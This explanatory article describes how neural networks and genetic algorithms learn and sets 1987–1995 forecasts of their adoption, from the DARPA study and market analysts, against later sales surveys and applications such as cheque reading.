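# Neural networks and genetic algorithms: early forecasts of their rise and when they came into wide use

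## How the two methods learn, and what counts as widespread use

Neural networks and genetic algorithms are two ways of making a computer learn a task without a person writing out how to do it. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns from examples by changing the strengths of the connections. A genetic algorithm is a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by selection, recombination and random mutation. Researchers borrowed the first idea from the brain and the second from evolution. Work on both began in the early decades of computing and revived in the 1980s. From the late 1980s, government studies, market analysts and futurists predicted that both would soon be in wide use. How those predictions turned out depends on what the two methods can do and on what "wide use" means.

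### How a neural network learns

Each unit in a neural network receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of the connection it came along) and adds up the results. Usually it then passes the sum through a curve that keeps the output within fixed limits. Units form layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer gives the network's answer, and the units in any layers between them are called hidden units. During training, the program compares each output with a target, the right answer for that example. The error is a number that grows with the gap between the two. The learning rate, a small number the researcher chooses, sets how far the weights move after each comparison.

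The smallest possible case has one input, one weight and one output, and leaves out the curve. If the input is 2 and the weight is 0.2, the output is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is 0.6 short of a target of 1. A common measure of error is half the squared gap, here ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2, so a slightly larger weight would give a smaller error. The program raises the weight by the learning rate times the size of the slope. With a learning rate of 0.1, that is 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12, which brings the weight to 0.32. The same input now gives 0.32 × 2 = 0.64, and the error drops to about 0.065.

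The change in the weight is the learning rate × (target − output) × input. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, call this the delta rule and trace it to work by Widrow and Hoff in 1960. They show that it amounts to gradient descent, which moves the weight downhill on a surface whose height is the error. In the example, each further step closes 40% of the remaining gap, so the weight approaches 0.5, where the output is exactly right. A learning rate of 0.25 would reach that weight in one step. A rate above 0.5 would overshoot so far that the error would grow.

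Without hidden units, though, a network cannot learn some tasks, however long it is trained. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with no hidden units tends to give similar answers only to similar inputs, but the input pairs 00 and 11 have nothing in common and need the same answer. Minsky and Papert analysed this limit in 1969, eleven years after the first grand claims for the perceptron, an early network without hidden units. Adding one hidden unit is enough to solve exclusive-or. In Rumelhart and colleagues' solution, the hidden unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2, which cancels the +1 from each input.

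Hidden units were difficult to train because the examples give the right answer only for the output, so the delta rule has no error to work with in the middle of the network. Backpropagation computes how each weight contributed to the output error, so that the program can adjust all the weights at once. A forward pass works out the outputs layer by layer, starting from the input. A backward pass then starts from the error at the output and gives each hidden unit a share of it, in proportion to the weights on the connections leading out of that unit and to the slope of its curve. With that share in place of (target − output) for the hidden units, the delta rule applies to every weight in the network.

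Suppose one hidden unit now sits between the input and the output, again with no curves. The input is 2, the first weight 0.5 and the second 0.4, so the hidden unit puts out 1 and the network puts out 0.4, which is 0.6 short as before. The hidden unit's share of the gap is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The second weight rises by 0.1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06 and the first by 0.1 × 0.24 × 2 = 0.048, and the output goes from 0.4 to about 0.504. A third or a tenth layer adds more multiplications of the same sort. (Practical networks do need the curves, because hidden units without them add no power. The curves must also be smooth: a unit that simply snaps from off to on has no usable slope.)

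Most scientists first saw the method in a four-page letter to *Nature*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. The three credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with finding variants independently. In their 1985 report, they presented two things as new. They had an efficient way of computing the slopes for hidden units, and evidence that local minima (hollows in the error surface where a downhill walk stops short of the best solution) did little harm in a wide variety of tasks.

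The letter also showed hidden units learning useful features that nobody had specified. One network learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, each fact consisting of a person, a relationship and a second person. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, it got the other four right. One hidden unit distinguished the English from the Italians, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Four unseen facts are a small test, and the other main demonstration was just as small. In it, a network needed 1,425 sweeps through 64 patterns to learn whether a row of six bits was symmetrical. Although the field uses biological language, Rumelhart and colleagues cautioned that the procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

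### How a genetic algorithm learns

A genetic algorithm represents each candidate solution as a string, most often of ones and zeros, and scores it without using slopes. The score is called the candidate's fitness. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the example of a robot that has to cross a room. Two bits encode a move (forward, backward, left or right), so 200 bits encode a route of 100 moves. The closer the robot ends up to the exit, the higher the route's fitness.

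The program starts with a population of random strings and scores them all. Selection then picks pairs of parents, favouring the fitter strings. Crossover cuts both parents at the same point and swaps the pieces, which makes two children. Mutation flips each bit with a small probability, perhaps one in a thousand. The children replace the old population, and the next generation begins. Mitchell says a typical run lasts 50 to 500 generations or more, and warns that success often depends heavily on details such as population size and the rates of crossover and mutation.

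Crossover can be illustrated with six-bit strings whose fitness is the number of ones they contain. The strings 111000 and 000111 both score 3. Cutting both in the middle and swapping their right-hand halves produces 111111, which scores the maximum of 6, and 000000, which scores 0. Selection favours the first child, and the second will probably leave no offspring. Of the five places to cut, only the middle one produces a perfect child from these parents, although each of the others still produces one child better than either parent. Crossover only rearranges existing bits, so the children have six ones between them, as the parents did. If every string in the population had a zero in the fourth position, crossover could never put a one there, but mutation could.

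The score has to reward partial success, or selection has no basis for favouring one imperfect string over another. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, analyses an extreme case devised by Nowlan and Hinton, one of the three researchers behind the backpropagation papers. Each string describes 20 connections in a network, and only one of the roughly one million possible settings works. A genetic algorithm then does no better than trying every setting in turn. Hinton and Nowlan solved this by leaving some of the positions open and allowing each individual 1,000 random guesses at them during its "lifetime". The sooner an individual found the right setting, the higher its fitness. Strings that were nearly right then had a good chance of scoring something, so the population could gradually approach the right setting.

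John Holland of the University of Michigan developed genetic algorithms in the 1960s. In *Genetic Algorithms*, an article for general readers, he writes that earlier attempts to breed programs fared poorly because they relied on mutation and neglected mating. His 1975 book made crossover central and gave a mathematical theory of why it should help. According to the theory, good solutions contain building blocks, which are small groups of bits that raise fitness. Each string tests many blocks at once; 11011001, for example, tests "starts with 11", "starts and ends with 1" and many other patterns. Blocks that do well spread through the population, and crossover tries them in new combinations.

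Holland meant this to apply far beyond computing. The 1992 MIT Press edition of his *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* takes its examples from genetics, economics, game-playing and pattern recognition. According to *Adaptive Computation*, an appreciative article on Holland's legacy in *Communications of the ACM*, the most controversial point about the work is whether real populations of strings behave as the theory predicts. The article leaves that question unsettled. Users don't need an answer to use the algorithm, because they can run it, look at the scores and keep whatever works.

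### Why people grouped the two together

The main commercial form of AI in the 1980s was the expert system, a program that applies rules its builders have collected from human experts. Builders might interview a good mechanic, for example, and write hundreds of rules such as "if the engine turns over but does not start, check the fuel". This approach suits work that experts can put into words much better than things people do without being able to explain how. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, a magazine article from the period, lists recognising faces, learning to walk and reading printed text among the tasks that need an enormous number of rules. Defense Media Network, a publisher of military and technology news, later gave the example of collecting pictures of refugees, which would require rules for spotting a refugee that are very hard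 to write.

Compared with expert systems, the two learning methods seemed closely related. In 1990, Belew counted them among the most promising approaches to machine learning and noted that both came from the study of natural systems, though he thought the resemblance to nature had often become only a metaphor. Mitchell described the split between expert systems and the learning methods as one between "top-down" and "bottom-up". Early AI researchers had expected to write down the rules of intelligence directly, but many of their successors thought the rules were too complex for that and preferred to program something simple and let the complex behaviour emerge from it. Michalewicz, in *A Perspective on Evolutionary Computation*, lists both methods among those that rely on analogies to nature, and credits massively parallel computers with making such methods practical.

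Researchers were also combining the two methods. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, called the combination "already popular". Some groups used a genetic algorithm to find a network's weights, and others used one to choose its layout. Chalmers evolved the learning rule itself. Each string of 35 bits encoded a formula for changing a weight, and its fitness was how well small networks learned a set of tasks using that formula. The initial formulas taught the networks nothing useful, but the population evolved several that worked, including the delta rule, which moved the weight from 0.2 to 0.32 in the example above. Chalmers acknowledged that he had picked a family of formulas that he knew contained the delta rule.

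The two methods were less opposed to expert systems than slogans made them sound. Holland's main application, the classifier system, used a genetic algorithm to evolve if-then rules, and Chalmers observed that a believer in neural networks would find the outcome somewhat unsatisfying because it was symbolic computation again. In engineering, the approaches could work together. Holland reports a case from the design of a jet engine turbine with at least 100 variables. An engineer working alone took about eight weeks to reach a satisfactory design. With an expert system, an engineer needed less than a day and got twice the improvement. An engineer then gave the expert system's designs to a genetic algorithm as a starting population, and in two days had three times the improvement of the manual design. The expert system had stalled where further improvement required changing many variables together.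 This is one case, reported by the method's inventor, but it shows that the approaches can complement each other.

The turbine also shows how differently the two learning methods work in practice. Backpropagation needs a program in which every step responds smoothly to small changes, and usually examples with known answers. A genetic algorithm can work from an engine simulator's final score alone, without access to its inner workings, but it generally needs many more trials than backpropagation would. Each trial of a turbine design took about 30 seconds on a workstation of the time. A forecast that neural networks and genetic algorithms would spread together therefore covered two technologies with different requirements and customers.

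### What counts as widespread use

"In wide use" can mean at least five things, and a method may meet these definitions decades apart. In an invented example, an analyst predicts in 1990 that a new learning method will be in wide use by 2000. A cement maker becomes the first paying customer in 1992, and by 1998 the method is a standard part of kiln control. In 2007 it reaches most households inside a kitchen appliance, though the owners have never heard of the method. By 2015 a large share of firms choose it deliberately. At the end of 2026 it still accounts for a tiny part of the world's computing.

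| Measure | Definition: the date when... | Invented case | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial use | a paying customer first relies on the method | 1992 | −8 |
| Routine use in an industry | the method is a standard component in at least one industry | 1998 | −2 |
| Mass use inside products | most people in rich countries use products that contain the method, whether or not they know it | 2007 | +7 |
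| Mass knowing use | a large share of people or firms deliberately use systems built on the method | 2015 | +15 |
| Majority of computation | more than half of all computer operations go to the method | not yet | more than +26 |

The last column gives the forecast error, which is the year the predicted event happened minus the year it was predicted for. A positive number means the forecast was too early, and a negative number means the event happened sooner than predicted. The analyst in the example can fairly claim success on the first two measures, since "by 2000" allows for an earlier arrival. A critic who has households or deliberate users in mind can just as fairly call the same forecast seven or fifteen years too early.

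A first sale is easier to date than some of the other measures because it leaves a contract or a press report. The date of mass knowing use is uncertain by some years because "a large share" has no exact threshold. The date when a method took up the majority of computation can only be roughly estimated, since nobody counts all computer operations. The five dates also need not fall in the order of the table. For example, a few very large data centres could in principle use most of the world's computing on a method that hardly anyone had chosen to use.

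Calculating forecast error also requires both a predicted year and the year the event happened. A prediction that something will happen "soon" gives no year, so its error can't be calculated, however wrong it proved. If the event has not happened yet, only a minimum error can be calculated, and it grows by one year with each year that passes.

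## Forecasts made during the neural network revival, 1987 to 1993

The best-known early forecast about neural networks gave no date. In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research, which paid for his work, presented the perceptron to reporters in Washington. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected the machine one day to see, speak, walk, copy itself and "be conscious of its existence". Future versions would recognise people and call them by name, and instant spoken translation was supposedly only one difficult step beyond that. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the demonstration behind these claims. An IBM 704 computer simulated a perceptron that had to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of its field of view, and it was correct 97 times out of 100. The program judged likeness by how much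 two images overlapped, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size in random positions. After Minsky and Papert's 1969 analysis of the perceptron's limits, most of the funding went elsewhere. The Pentagon's 1988 study and the popular press both retold this story before making their own forecasts.

### The DARPA study

By 1987 neural networks were again attracting large audiences and funding. About 2,000 people attended a conference in San Diego that June, and Europe and Japan had begun to promote national programmes. That summer, Jasper Lupo of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, gathered advisers to plan an American programme. They called for position papers and received almost 300. Lupo noted that some people saw neural networks as old ideas in new packaging, while others saw a new era in computers. DARPA therefore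 asked Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at MIT, to organise a national study. The study ran from October 1987 to February 1988, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) is the full technical report.

Five panels carried out the study. One compared neural networks with rival techniques, and the others covered theory, simulation tools, applications and advanced hardware. A sixth panel wrote a plan for DARPA. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, co-inventor of the delta rule, directed the study. Members heard about 250 presentations in five months. Many members were leading proponents of neural networks, and a few worked for companies that sold them, so the group was not disinterested. But they invited Minsky to a workshop, and the physicist Richard Feynman asked them what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew that, and how well other techniques did the same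 job.

In the volume's foreword, Lupo gives a personal view, without naming a year, that neural networks will be "the next major advance in computing technology". Lupo reasons that computing had already mastered fast arithmetic and then, through expert systems, the handling of knowledge that people had written down, so machines that formed knowledge for themselves seemed the natural next step. The overview of the findings also names no year, but it is much more cautious. It considers neural networks highly unlikely to replace either databases or expert systems, and expects them to "find a niche within the whole scheme of information processing".

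Widrow warned in the director's overview that hype "casts a dark shadow" over the field and makes the work controversial among scientists. Widrow explained that researchers who talk about modelling the brain, or about building computers out of brain-like parts, will sound sensational even when their work is sober. Widrow's remedy was for the field to show that neural networks could solve certain important and difficult problems in a "unique and superior way".

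On the panels' own evidence, the field had not yet passed. Researchers described 77 applications to them, 31 of which were in vision. Only four had become working systems:

- a loan-risk program from Nestor, a neural network company in Rhode Island;
- a speech recogniser from Intel with a vocabulary of 100 words;
- a monitor that GTE was still installing in a fluorescent light bulb factory;
- a device that stabilised voice signals in virtually all long-distance telephone systems.

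The telephone device was the greatest commercial success of the four, but it had only one adjustable unit, so it was hardly a network. Judging by the other three, though, neural networks had reached or nearly reached first commercial use before most of the forecasters began work. Laboratory results were respectable. One network distinguished sonar echoes of a metal cylinder from those of a rock 90% of the time. Another classified spoken vowels with the same error rate as the best conventional method, though Widrow had asked for networks to outperform conventional methods.

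The panels gave dates for their hardware forecasts. They measured a network's size by its number of connections and a computer's speed by how many connections it could process per second, with each connection requiring one multiplication and one addition. Simulators at the time processed roughly 10 million connections per second. The panels estimated that a fly processes a billion per second and a human brain ten million billion.

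Section 2.5 of the study describes how engineers might narrow this gap. Figure 2-24 shows possible improvements but does not date them. Chips made of gallium arsenide, a faster material than silicon, would raise speed, as would charge-coupled devices, which handle data as packets of electric charge. Denser memory and three-dimensional chips would raise storage. Running several processors together would increase both speed and storage by up to ten times. Figure 2-27 and the accompanying text give a timetable in years from early 1988. The performance figures for single technologies are approximate because they were read off the chart.

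| Technology | Expected performance | Years ahead | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge-coupled device chips | about 10 billion connections per second | about 3 | 1991 |
| Hybrid analog-digital chips | about 100 billion connections per second | about 3 | 1991 |
| Analog storage | about 1 billion connections held | 4 | 1992 |
| Several gallium arsenide chips combined | about 10 billion connections per second | within 5 | by 1993 |
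| All proposed chips and optical systems | up to 10 billion connections held and 1 trillion processed per second | 5 or 6 | 1993 or 1994 |

The forecast in the last row is for an increase from 10 million to 1 trillion connections per second, or 100,000-fold, in five or six years. To achieve it, engineers would have had to double the speed about every four months, or about every five months if they started from the 120 million connections per second expected of an experimental machine called the MX-1. Under Moore's Law, the chip industry's long-run trend, the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. The panels based their figures on what designers of experimental chips and optical systems proposed to build, rather than on that trend, and they supposed that engineers could link a thousand or more chips together. The forecast also assumed that funding would follow.

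The hardware that eventually mattered was the ordinary digital chip, which the panels had rated poorly. They described such chips as mature but unable to hold many connections, and wrote that in the longer term neural networks would have to rely on new technologies such as analog chips and optics. Companies did build special neural chips, including an analog one from Intel, but according to Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA’s Role in Machine Learning*, steady progress in digital chips overtook them. Joshua Alspector had sat on the study's hardware panel and built special neural chips himself. In the same article Dan Hammerstrom, whose company made another of the early neural chips, puts the graphics processors of the time at 10 trillion operations per second. At two operations per connection, that is 5 trillion connections per second. By 2020 a digital chip had passed the target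 for 1993 or 1994 several times over, without gallium arsenide or optics.

Popular Science reported in February 1989 that DARPA expected electronic neurons to approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system within five years. "Bees are pretty smart compared with smart weapons," said Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research. Networks of that complexity would be able to detect stealth aircraft, survey battlefields and recognise targets by combining data from several sensors.

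An obvious weakness of the comparison with animals is that a machine with as many connections as a bee has no bee-like abilities until someone finds the right weights. The panels admitted that too little was known about how training time would grow on large, real problems. They were also inconsistent about whether hardware was holding the field back. In their general conclusions they said that it was, and warned that without better machines neural networks would "once again drift off into the wilderness". But their survey showed that existing applications used only a small part of the capacity already available. The panels blamed this on a lack of funding, which had kept most application work on cheap personal computers. They may well be right, and Alspector and Dietterich also name insufficient computation as a large part of why earlier researchers could not train networks with many layers.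 The 1988 survey did not settle the question, however. A few groups had already run networks on Cray supercomputers and other large machines, but the panels reported that all the working systems ran on personal computers.

### What DARPA paid for

The study led to a proposal for an eight-year programme costing $390 million, which the press rounded to $400 million. Pennisi's 1988 news article, *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, put the cost at more than $400 million. *Military Funding*, an essay on a Swarthmore College website, says that DARPA had chosen seven defence applications, all of them complex sonar, radar or infrared systems. Lupo presented the plan at a conference in July 1988 and, according to Olazaran, told the audience that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb".

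$390 million over eight years is about $49 million a year. In 1987, the DARPA office that funded most of the agency's computer science spent $47 million on all of AI and robotics, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the agency's AI programme. By 1989 the office's new head, Jacob Schwartz, had cut that budget to less than $31 million. He regarded expert systems as a dead end and cut them especially hard, but he began to fund neural modelling.

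In the autumn of 1988 DARPA committed $33 million, but accounts differ on how long this was meant to last. The Los Angeles Times news column *The Nation* (1988) gave 17 months, The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* described a two-year "seed grant" programme, and Olazaran gives 28 months. These durations imply spending of between $14 million and $23 million a year, roughly 30% to 50% of the proposed rate. The programme's purpose was also narrower than the proposal's. Contractors were to compare neural networks with conventional methods on sonar signals, continuous speech and target recognition, and DARPA would then decide whether to invest more.

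Fields openly called it a gamble. Small networks did small things on small problems, and Fields explained the belief that large networks would do large things on large ones, but said that the theory was not good enough to support this and only experiments could settle it. The whole forecast depended on this belief, and Fields put it more carefully than the statement about the atom bomb. The first results were apparently good enough to continue. Alspector and Dietterich report that DARPA followed the exploratory phase with a full-scale programme, making eight years in all, and that neural networks were clearly superior in evaluations on speech, sonar and target recognition. DARPA thus kept to the proposed length, but spent far less per year than proposed, at least at the start.

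### Promises in the press

Much of the excitement outside government came from a tape recording that Terrence Sejnowski, a biophysicist at Johns Hopkins University, played to audiences. It was the output of NETtalk, a network that had learned to pronounce English text. The voice began with babble and, after a night's training, spoke recognisable words. Olazaran reports that after about 12 hours of computing on a text of 1,024 words, NETtalk pronounced that text with 95% accuracy and a fresh passage from the same speaker with 78%. DECtalk, a commercial product that used hand-written rules, performed better. But DECtalk had taken about 15 years of research and NETtalk a summer, and enthusiasts based their conclusions on the speed of progress rather than on how well NETtalk performed. Dennis Klatt, whose work was the basis of DECtalk, objected that the comparable part of it had taken only three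 years. Nobody had turned NETtalk into a product by the time Olazaran wrote.

Popular Science predicted many uses for neural networks. The armed forces would use them for target recognition, self-steering tanks and missiles that chased their targets. Businesses would use them for handwriting and face recognition, and as loan officers and bond traders. Factories would use them for robot control and automatic inspection. The magazine was optimistic because of cheap memory, faster computers and better learning rules, above all backpropagation, but it did not say when any of these uses would become widespread. Nestor had already developed networks that screened mortgage applications, verified signatures and read handwritten numbers on cheques, so some of the predicted uses were hardly forecasts.

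The computer trade press was more guarded. In February 1988, Computerworld ran an article headlined "Neural networks: Glamour and glitches", which the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation revisits in *Neural networks generate interest and innovation in artificial intelligence*. An industry leader predicted in the article that neural networks would be "the tool of choice" for analysing large databases, again without giving a date. The article also reported researchers' concerns that a network might rely on irrelevant variables, that it could not explain its decisions as a rule-based system could, and that some problems involved so much data that they would need special hardware.

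In *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across The U.S*, Johnson counted dozens of small new companies, and customers could already buy programs for predicting the stock market. By early 1989 more than 100 companies were working on neural networks, among them IBM, AT&T, Texas Instruments, NEC and Fujitsu. MIT Lincoln Laboratory observed that the start-ups concentrated on systems and software with which customers could teach themselves about neural networks and experiment. Tom Schwartz, a consultant in the field, told Popular Science that 99% of what people called neural networks were software simulations on conventional computers. Sales to experimenters showed that people were curious about neural networks, but those customers might not buy again.

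### Market forecasts for 1995 and 1998

Market analysts went further than the DARPA panels, which had put dates only on hardware, and predicted sales for particular years. Browne and Yeghiazarian (1993), in *Neural Networks in Business*, quote Stewart's 1991 estimate that sales of neural network products would grow from $140 million that year to $1 billion in 1995. This implies growth of about 63% a year. At that rate, sales would be $612 million in 1994, so growth in the final year would account for nearly 40% of the 1995 total.

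Market Intelligence Research, a firm in Mountain View, California, made a second forecast. It covered both neural networks and fuzzy logic, a method that lets a controller work with degrees ("fairly warm") instead of yes or no. Tech Monitor reported that the firm put the combined market at just over $300 million in 1991 and nearly $10 billion in 1998, with neural networks growing by 46% a year and fuzzy logic by 76%. The firm thought the two markets were about equal in 1991, so each started at about $150 million. The other amounts in the table follow from the growth rates.

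| Forecast | 1991 | 1995 | 1998 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart, neural networks | $140 million | $1 billion | no forecast | 63% |
| Market Intelligence Research, neural networks | about $150 million | about $680 million | about $2.1 billion | 46% |
| Market Intelligence Research, fuzzy logic | about $150 million | about $1.4 billion | about $7.8 billion | 76% |

The two forecasts for neural networks are closer than their growth rates suggest. A market of $150 million growing 46% a year would reach about $995 million in 1996, a year after Stewart expected the market to reach $1 billion.

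Analysts produced such figures by estimating the current year's sales and applying a compound annual growth rate. Small changes in the rate have large effects on the result. If Stewart's market had grown by 30% a year instead of 63%, it would have reached $400 million in 1995. Growth rates are hard to estimate in a young market, because a few large contracts can produce a high percentage when sales are tiny, and the first customers may be quite unlike the later ones. Market Intelligence Research estimated that development tools and custom applications made up 90% of the combined market. Its forecast depended on standard software and chips, then a small part of the market, becoming the main business.

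Recent growth of a little over 50% a year would have taken the combined market to about $5 billion by 1998. The firm forecast $10 billion because it also assumed that growth would speed up, with sales nearly doubling every year until 1996. These figures fit together badly, since a market that doubled every year from $300 million would reach $9.6 billion in 1996 and then have almost no growth left for the next two years. Tech Monitor also reported that neural networks would overtake fuzzy logic around the middle of the decade, yet at the stated rates fuzzy logic would be nearly four times as large by 1998. The headline figures seem more exact than the reasoning behind them, though the full report may have reconciled these claims.

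The analysts named a shortage of qualified people as the main obstacle and did not expect either technology to challenge the leading processor designs before 2000.

Even an accurate sales forecast would not have shown when neural networks came into wide use, because a billion dollars could buy a few thousand expensive industrial systems or many millions of cheap chips. In 1991, the markets for neural networks and fuzzy logic were about the same size in dollars. But Japanese manufacturers were putting fuzzy logic into washing machines and other appliances, so it was already in ordinary homes, while neural networks, according to Tech Monitor, had a reputation as laboratory toys. The markets were similar in size presumably because the fuzzy logic in a washing machine cost so little.

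## Neural networks in business in the 1990s, measured against the forecasts

In the mid-1990s, banks used neural networks to detect card fraud and read cheques, and most commercial text-recognition programs included one. Yet neural networks brought in only about a third of the revenue that analysts had predicted for 1995. The revenue figures come from a few rough surveys that cover different regions and count different things.

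### How much neural networks earned

The US Department of Commerce surveyed companies and universities for a report to Congress, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*. It estimated that worldwide sales of all kinds of AI were about $900 million in 1993, including about $600 million in North America. Neural networks and fuzzy logic together accounted for $150 million. The department gave no region for that figure, but it is almost certainly North American, because adding it to the $350 million for expert systems in North America and $64 million for language software gives $564 million, close to the North American total.

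Companies that sold neural networks took in only about $26 million of the $150 million, and fuzzy logic vendors about $6 million. Most of the rest was work that governments and corporations did for themselves, or networks built into other software. Selling any kind of AI was a poor business at the time. Dozens of vendors entered and left the market, and four publicly traded ones lost a combined $106 million on revenue of $473 million from 1988 to 1993. The department nevertheless projected fast growth for neural networks over the next decade and thought they would "perhaps overtake" expert systems.

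The best European figures come from a project summarised in *Stimulation Initiative for European Neural Applications (SIENA)*, by Kappen, Wiegerinck and colleagues. Six small organisations in five countries spent 18 months and 600,000 ECU on it. (The ECU, the European accounting unit before the euro, was then worth about $1.27.) They counted only working applications that made money, and rejected many candidates as prototypes or marketing hype. They identified about 175 suppliers, collected about 150 applications, and estimated the European Union market at 110 to 140 million ECU (about $140 to $178 million). The paper dates this estimate to the end of 1995 in one place and to 1996 in another, and gives annual growth as both 25% to 30% and 20% to 30%.

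The SIENA partners could not afford a full count, so they estimated the market's size in several ways. They asked suppliers which band their turnover fell into, then scaled up the total to account for suppliers they had missed. They also estimated how many people worked commercially on neural networks, multiplied that number by typical salaries, and added overheads and profit. They based a third estimate on their own knowledge of the trade. Finally, they compared each region's result with the size of its economy and made small adjustments.

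The turnover estimate is weak mainly because of how it was scaled up. Kappen and colleagues thought they had found about 80% of the commercial suppliers in the areas they covered. The summary of the project's white paper, published by SIENA, gives a figure of only "at least 40%" of all European suppliers, with more than 80% in some regions such as Britain and Spain. If the true share was 40%, scaling up from 80% would have given half the correct turnover. Some suppliers also refused to answer because the people asking were their competitors, and a few could not describe their products coherently.

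| What the estimate counts | Region | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and fuzzy logic, including in-house work | North America (inferred) | 1993 | $150 million |
| Sales by neural network vendors only | North America (inferred) | 1993 | $26 million |
| Commercial neural network activity, without universities and government research bodies | European Union | 1995 or 1996 | $140 million to $178 million |

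Few organisations used neural networks. SIENA estimated that users outnumbered suppliers by 10 or 20 to one. With 175 suppliers, that makes 1,750 to 3,500 users in the European Union, or up to about 9,000 if the project had found only 40% of the suppliers. Germany and Britain together accounted for more than half of the money. The project's partners found 22 users in Spain and two in Portugal.

### Why more firms did not use them

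In May 1994, 93 people met at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA research centre in California, to discuss the next ten years of neural networks. About 30% came from industry, 20% from universities, and the rest from government agencies and government-funded research centres. The workshop produced no sales figures, but its report, *A Decade of Neural Networks* (Kemeny and Thakoor, eds., 1994), records what well-informed Americans thought of the technology's position.

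Participants described some successes. A New York company sold Papnet, which used a neural network to screen smear tests for cancer, and Martin Marietta, a defence company, was putting a mammogram reader into service. Other projects were still trials, such as one at the London office of the Union Bank of Switzerland to test whether networks could predict currency markets. Participants agreed that neural networks had clearly beaten other methods in many cases but had not yet become routine.

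Workshop participants expected the greatest demand in four areas. In transport, small neural circuits would monitor car engines and help plan routes. In medicine, networks would help doctors interpret images and measurements, though participants expected legal obstacles and slow approval of new equipment. Factories would use networks for inspection, scheduling and process control, and people would use them to communicate with machines through handwriting and speech. Several participants added "smart houses" that managed their own heating and security. The report is vague about timing and states a period, ten years, only for industrial robots.

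The participants also warned that without a broad market soon, the field "may once again drift" and perhaps dissolve into some other approach to computing. DARPA's panels had used almost the same words in 1988, but they had blamed a shortage of hardware, whereas by 1994 the worry was a shortage of customers.

One reason for the shortage was that neural networks were hard to use well. According to Kemeny and Thakoor, non-specialists would try a network on a problem too difficult for them, fail, and dismiss the technology altogether. Tech Monitor reported an example from a conference in Oxford, where speakers described a robot that human trainers had taught to avoid obstacles. It never hit anything during training, but on its own it ran straight into obstacles, because one trainer had always steered to the left of them and the other to the right.

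The robot's behaviour follows from the usual measure of error, which is half the squared difference between the network's output and the example's answer. Suppose left is −1, right is +1 and straight ahead is 0, and half the examples say left and half say right. A network that always goes left has no error on half the examples and an error of ½ × 2² = 2 on the others, an average of 1. A network that goes straight ahead has an error of ½ on every example. Going straight ahead therefore minimises the error the trainers had chosen, even though it makes the robot collide.

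Firms also needed a lot of data. Lionel Tarassenko of Oxford University told the conference that even a single-layer network might need ten times as many examples as it had weights. All this preparation and checking might improve accuracy by only a few per cent, and a manager could not know in advance whether the gain would cover the cost. Steve Roberts, also of Oxford, thought the survival of neural networks in industry would depend on whether the firms that had adopted them made returns within five years.

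### Reading characters and cheques

Optical character recognition, or OCR, turns an image of text into characters a computer can store. It suited neural networks because people can read an untidy 4 easily but struggle to write rules for recognising one, and because banks and post offices had enormous numbers of examples. Joel Davis, guest editor of the Office of Naval Research's *Science to Applications* (1995), wrote that most commercial OCR systems used neural networks to classify characters and more traditional programs for the rest of the work. SIENA reported that OCR was by far the main use of neural networks in Spain. Companies there had generally started work around 1990, but most of their products did not go on sale until 1994.

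The best-documented system is an AT&T cheque reader, which LeCun, Bottou and colleagues describe in full in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). Its central network, LeNet-5, takes a 32-by-32-pixel image of one character and gives a score for each of 95 printable characters and for a "rubbish" class of smudges and badly cut pieces.

LeNet-5 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small sets of weights across the whole image. In the first layer, each set has 25 weights, which cover a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and detect a simple pattern, such as the end of a stroke. The network applies each of six sets at 28 × 28 = 784 positions, so it can detect these patterns anywhere in the image. Each set also has one extra adjustable number, so the layer has only 6 × 26 = 156 weights to learn, although it has 122,304 connections.

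The second layer averages the results in 2-by-2 blocks, which makes the exact position of a stroke less important. Later layers combine the simple patterns into larger ones. The complete network has about 345,000 connections but only 60,000 weights, because many connections share a weight. This sharing reduces the number of examples a network needs. The network learns its weights by backpropagation. LeCun and colleagues began with 500,000 images of characters, about eight for every weight, and made more by slightly distorting them.

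The system also has to find and separate the characters on a cheque before a network can recognise them. It first looks for places where the amount in figures might be, which is harder on business cheques because their layout varies. It then cuts each candidate into pieces of ink in several ways, since the right half of a badly cut 4 can look like a 1. LeNet-5 scores every piece. Another part of the program discards sequences that could not be an amount of money, and the system chooses the remaining reading with the best total score. If its confidence in that reading is too low, it passes the cheque to a person.

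The cheque reader could be useful long before it was reliable on every cheque, because people handled the doubtful cases. Banks considered automatic reading worthwhile if a machine could read half the cheques with less than 1% errors. The new system read 82% of 646 machine-printed business cheques correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. The previous system had read 68% correctly, also with 1% errors. LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement to a larger network trained on more data, better use of the rules for valid amounts, and a design that was easier to adjust.

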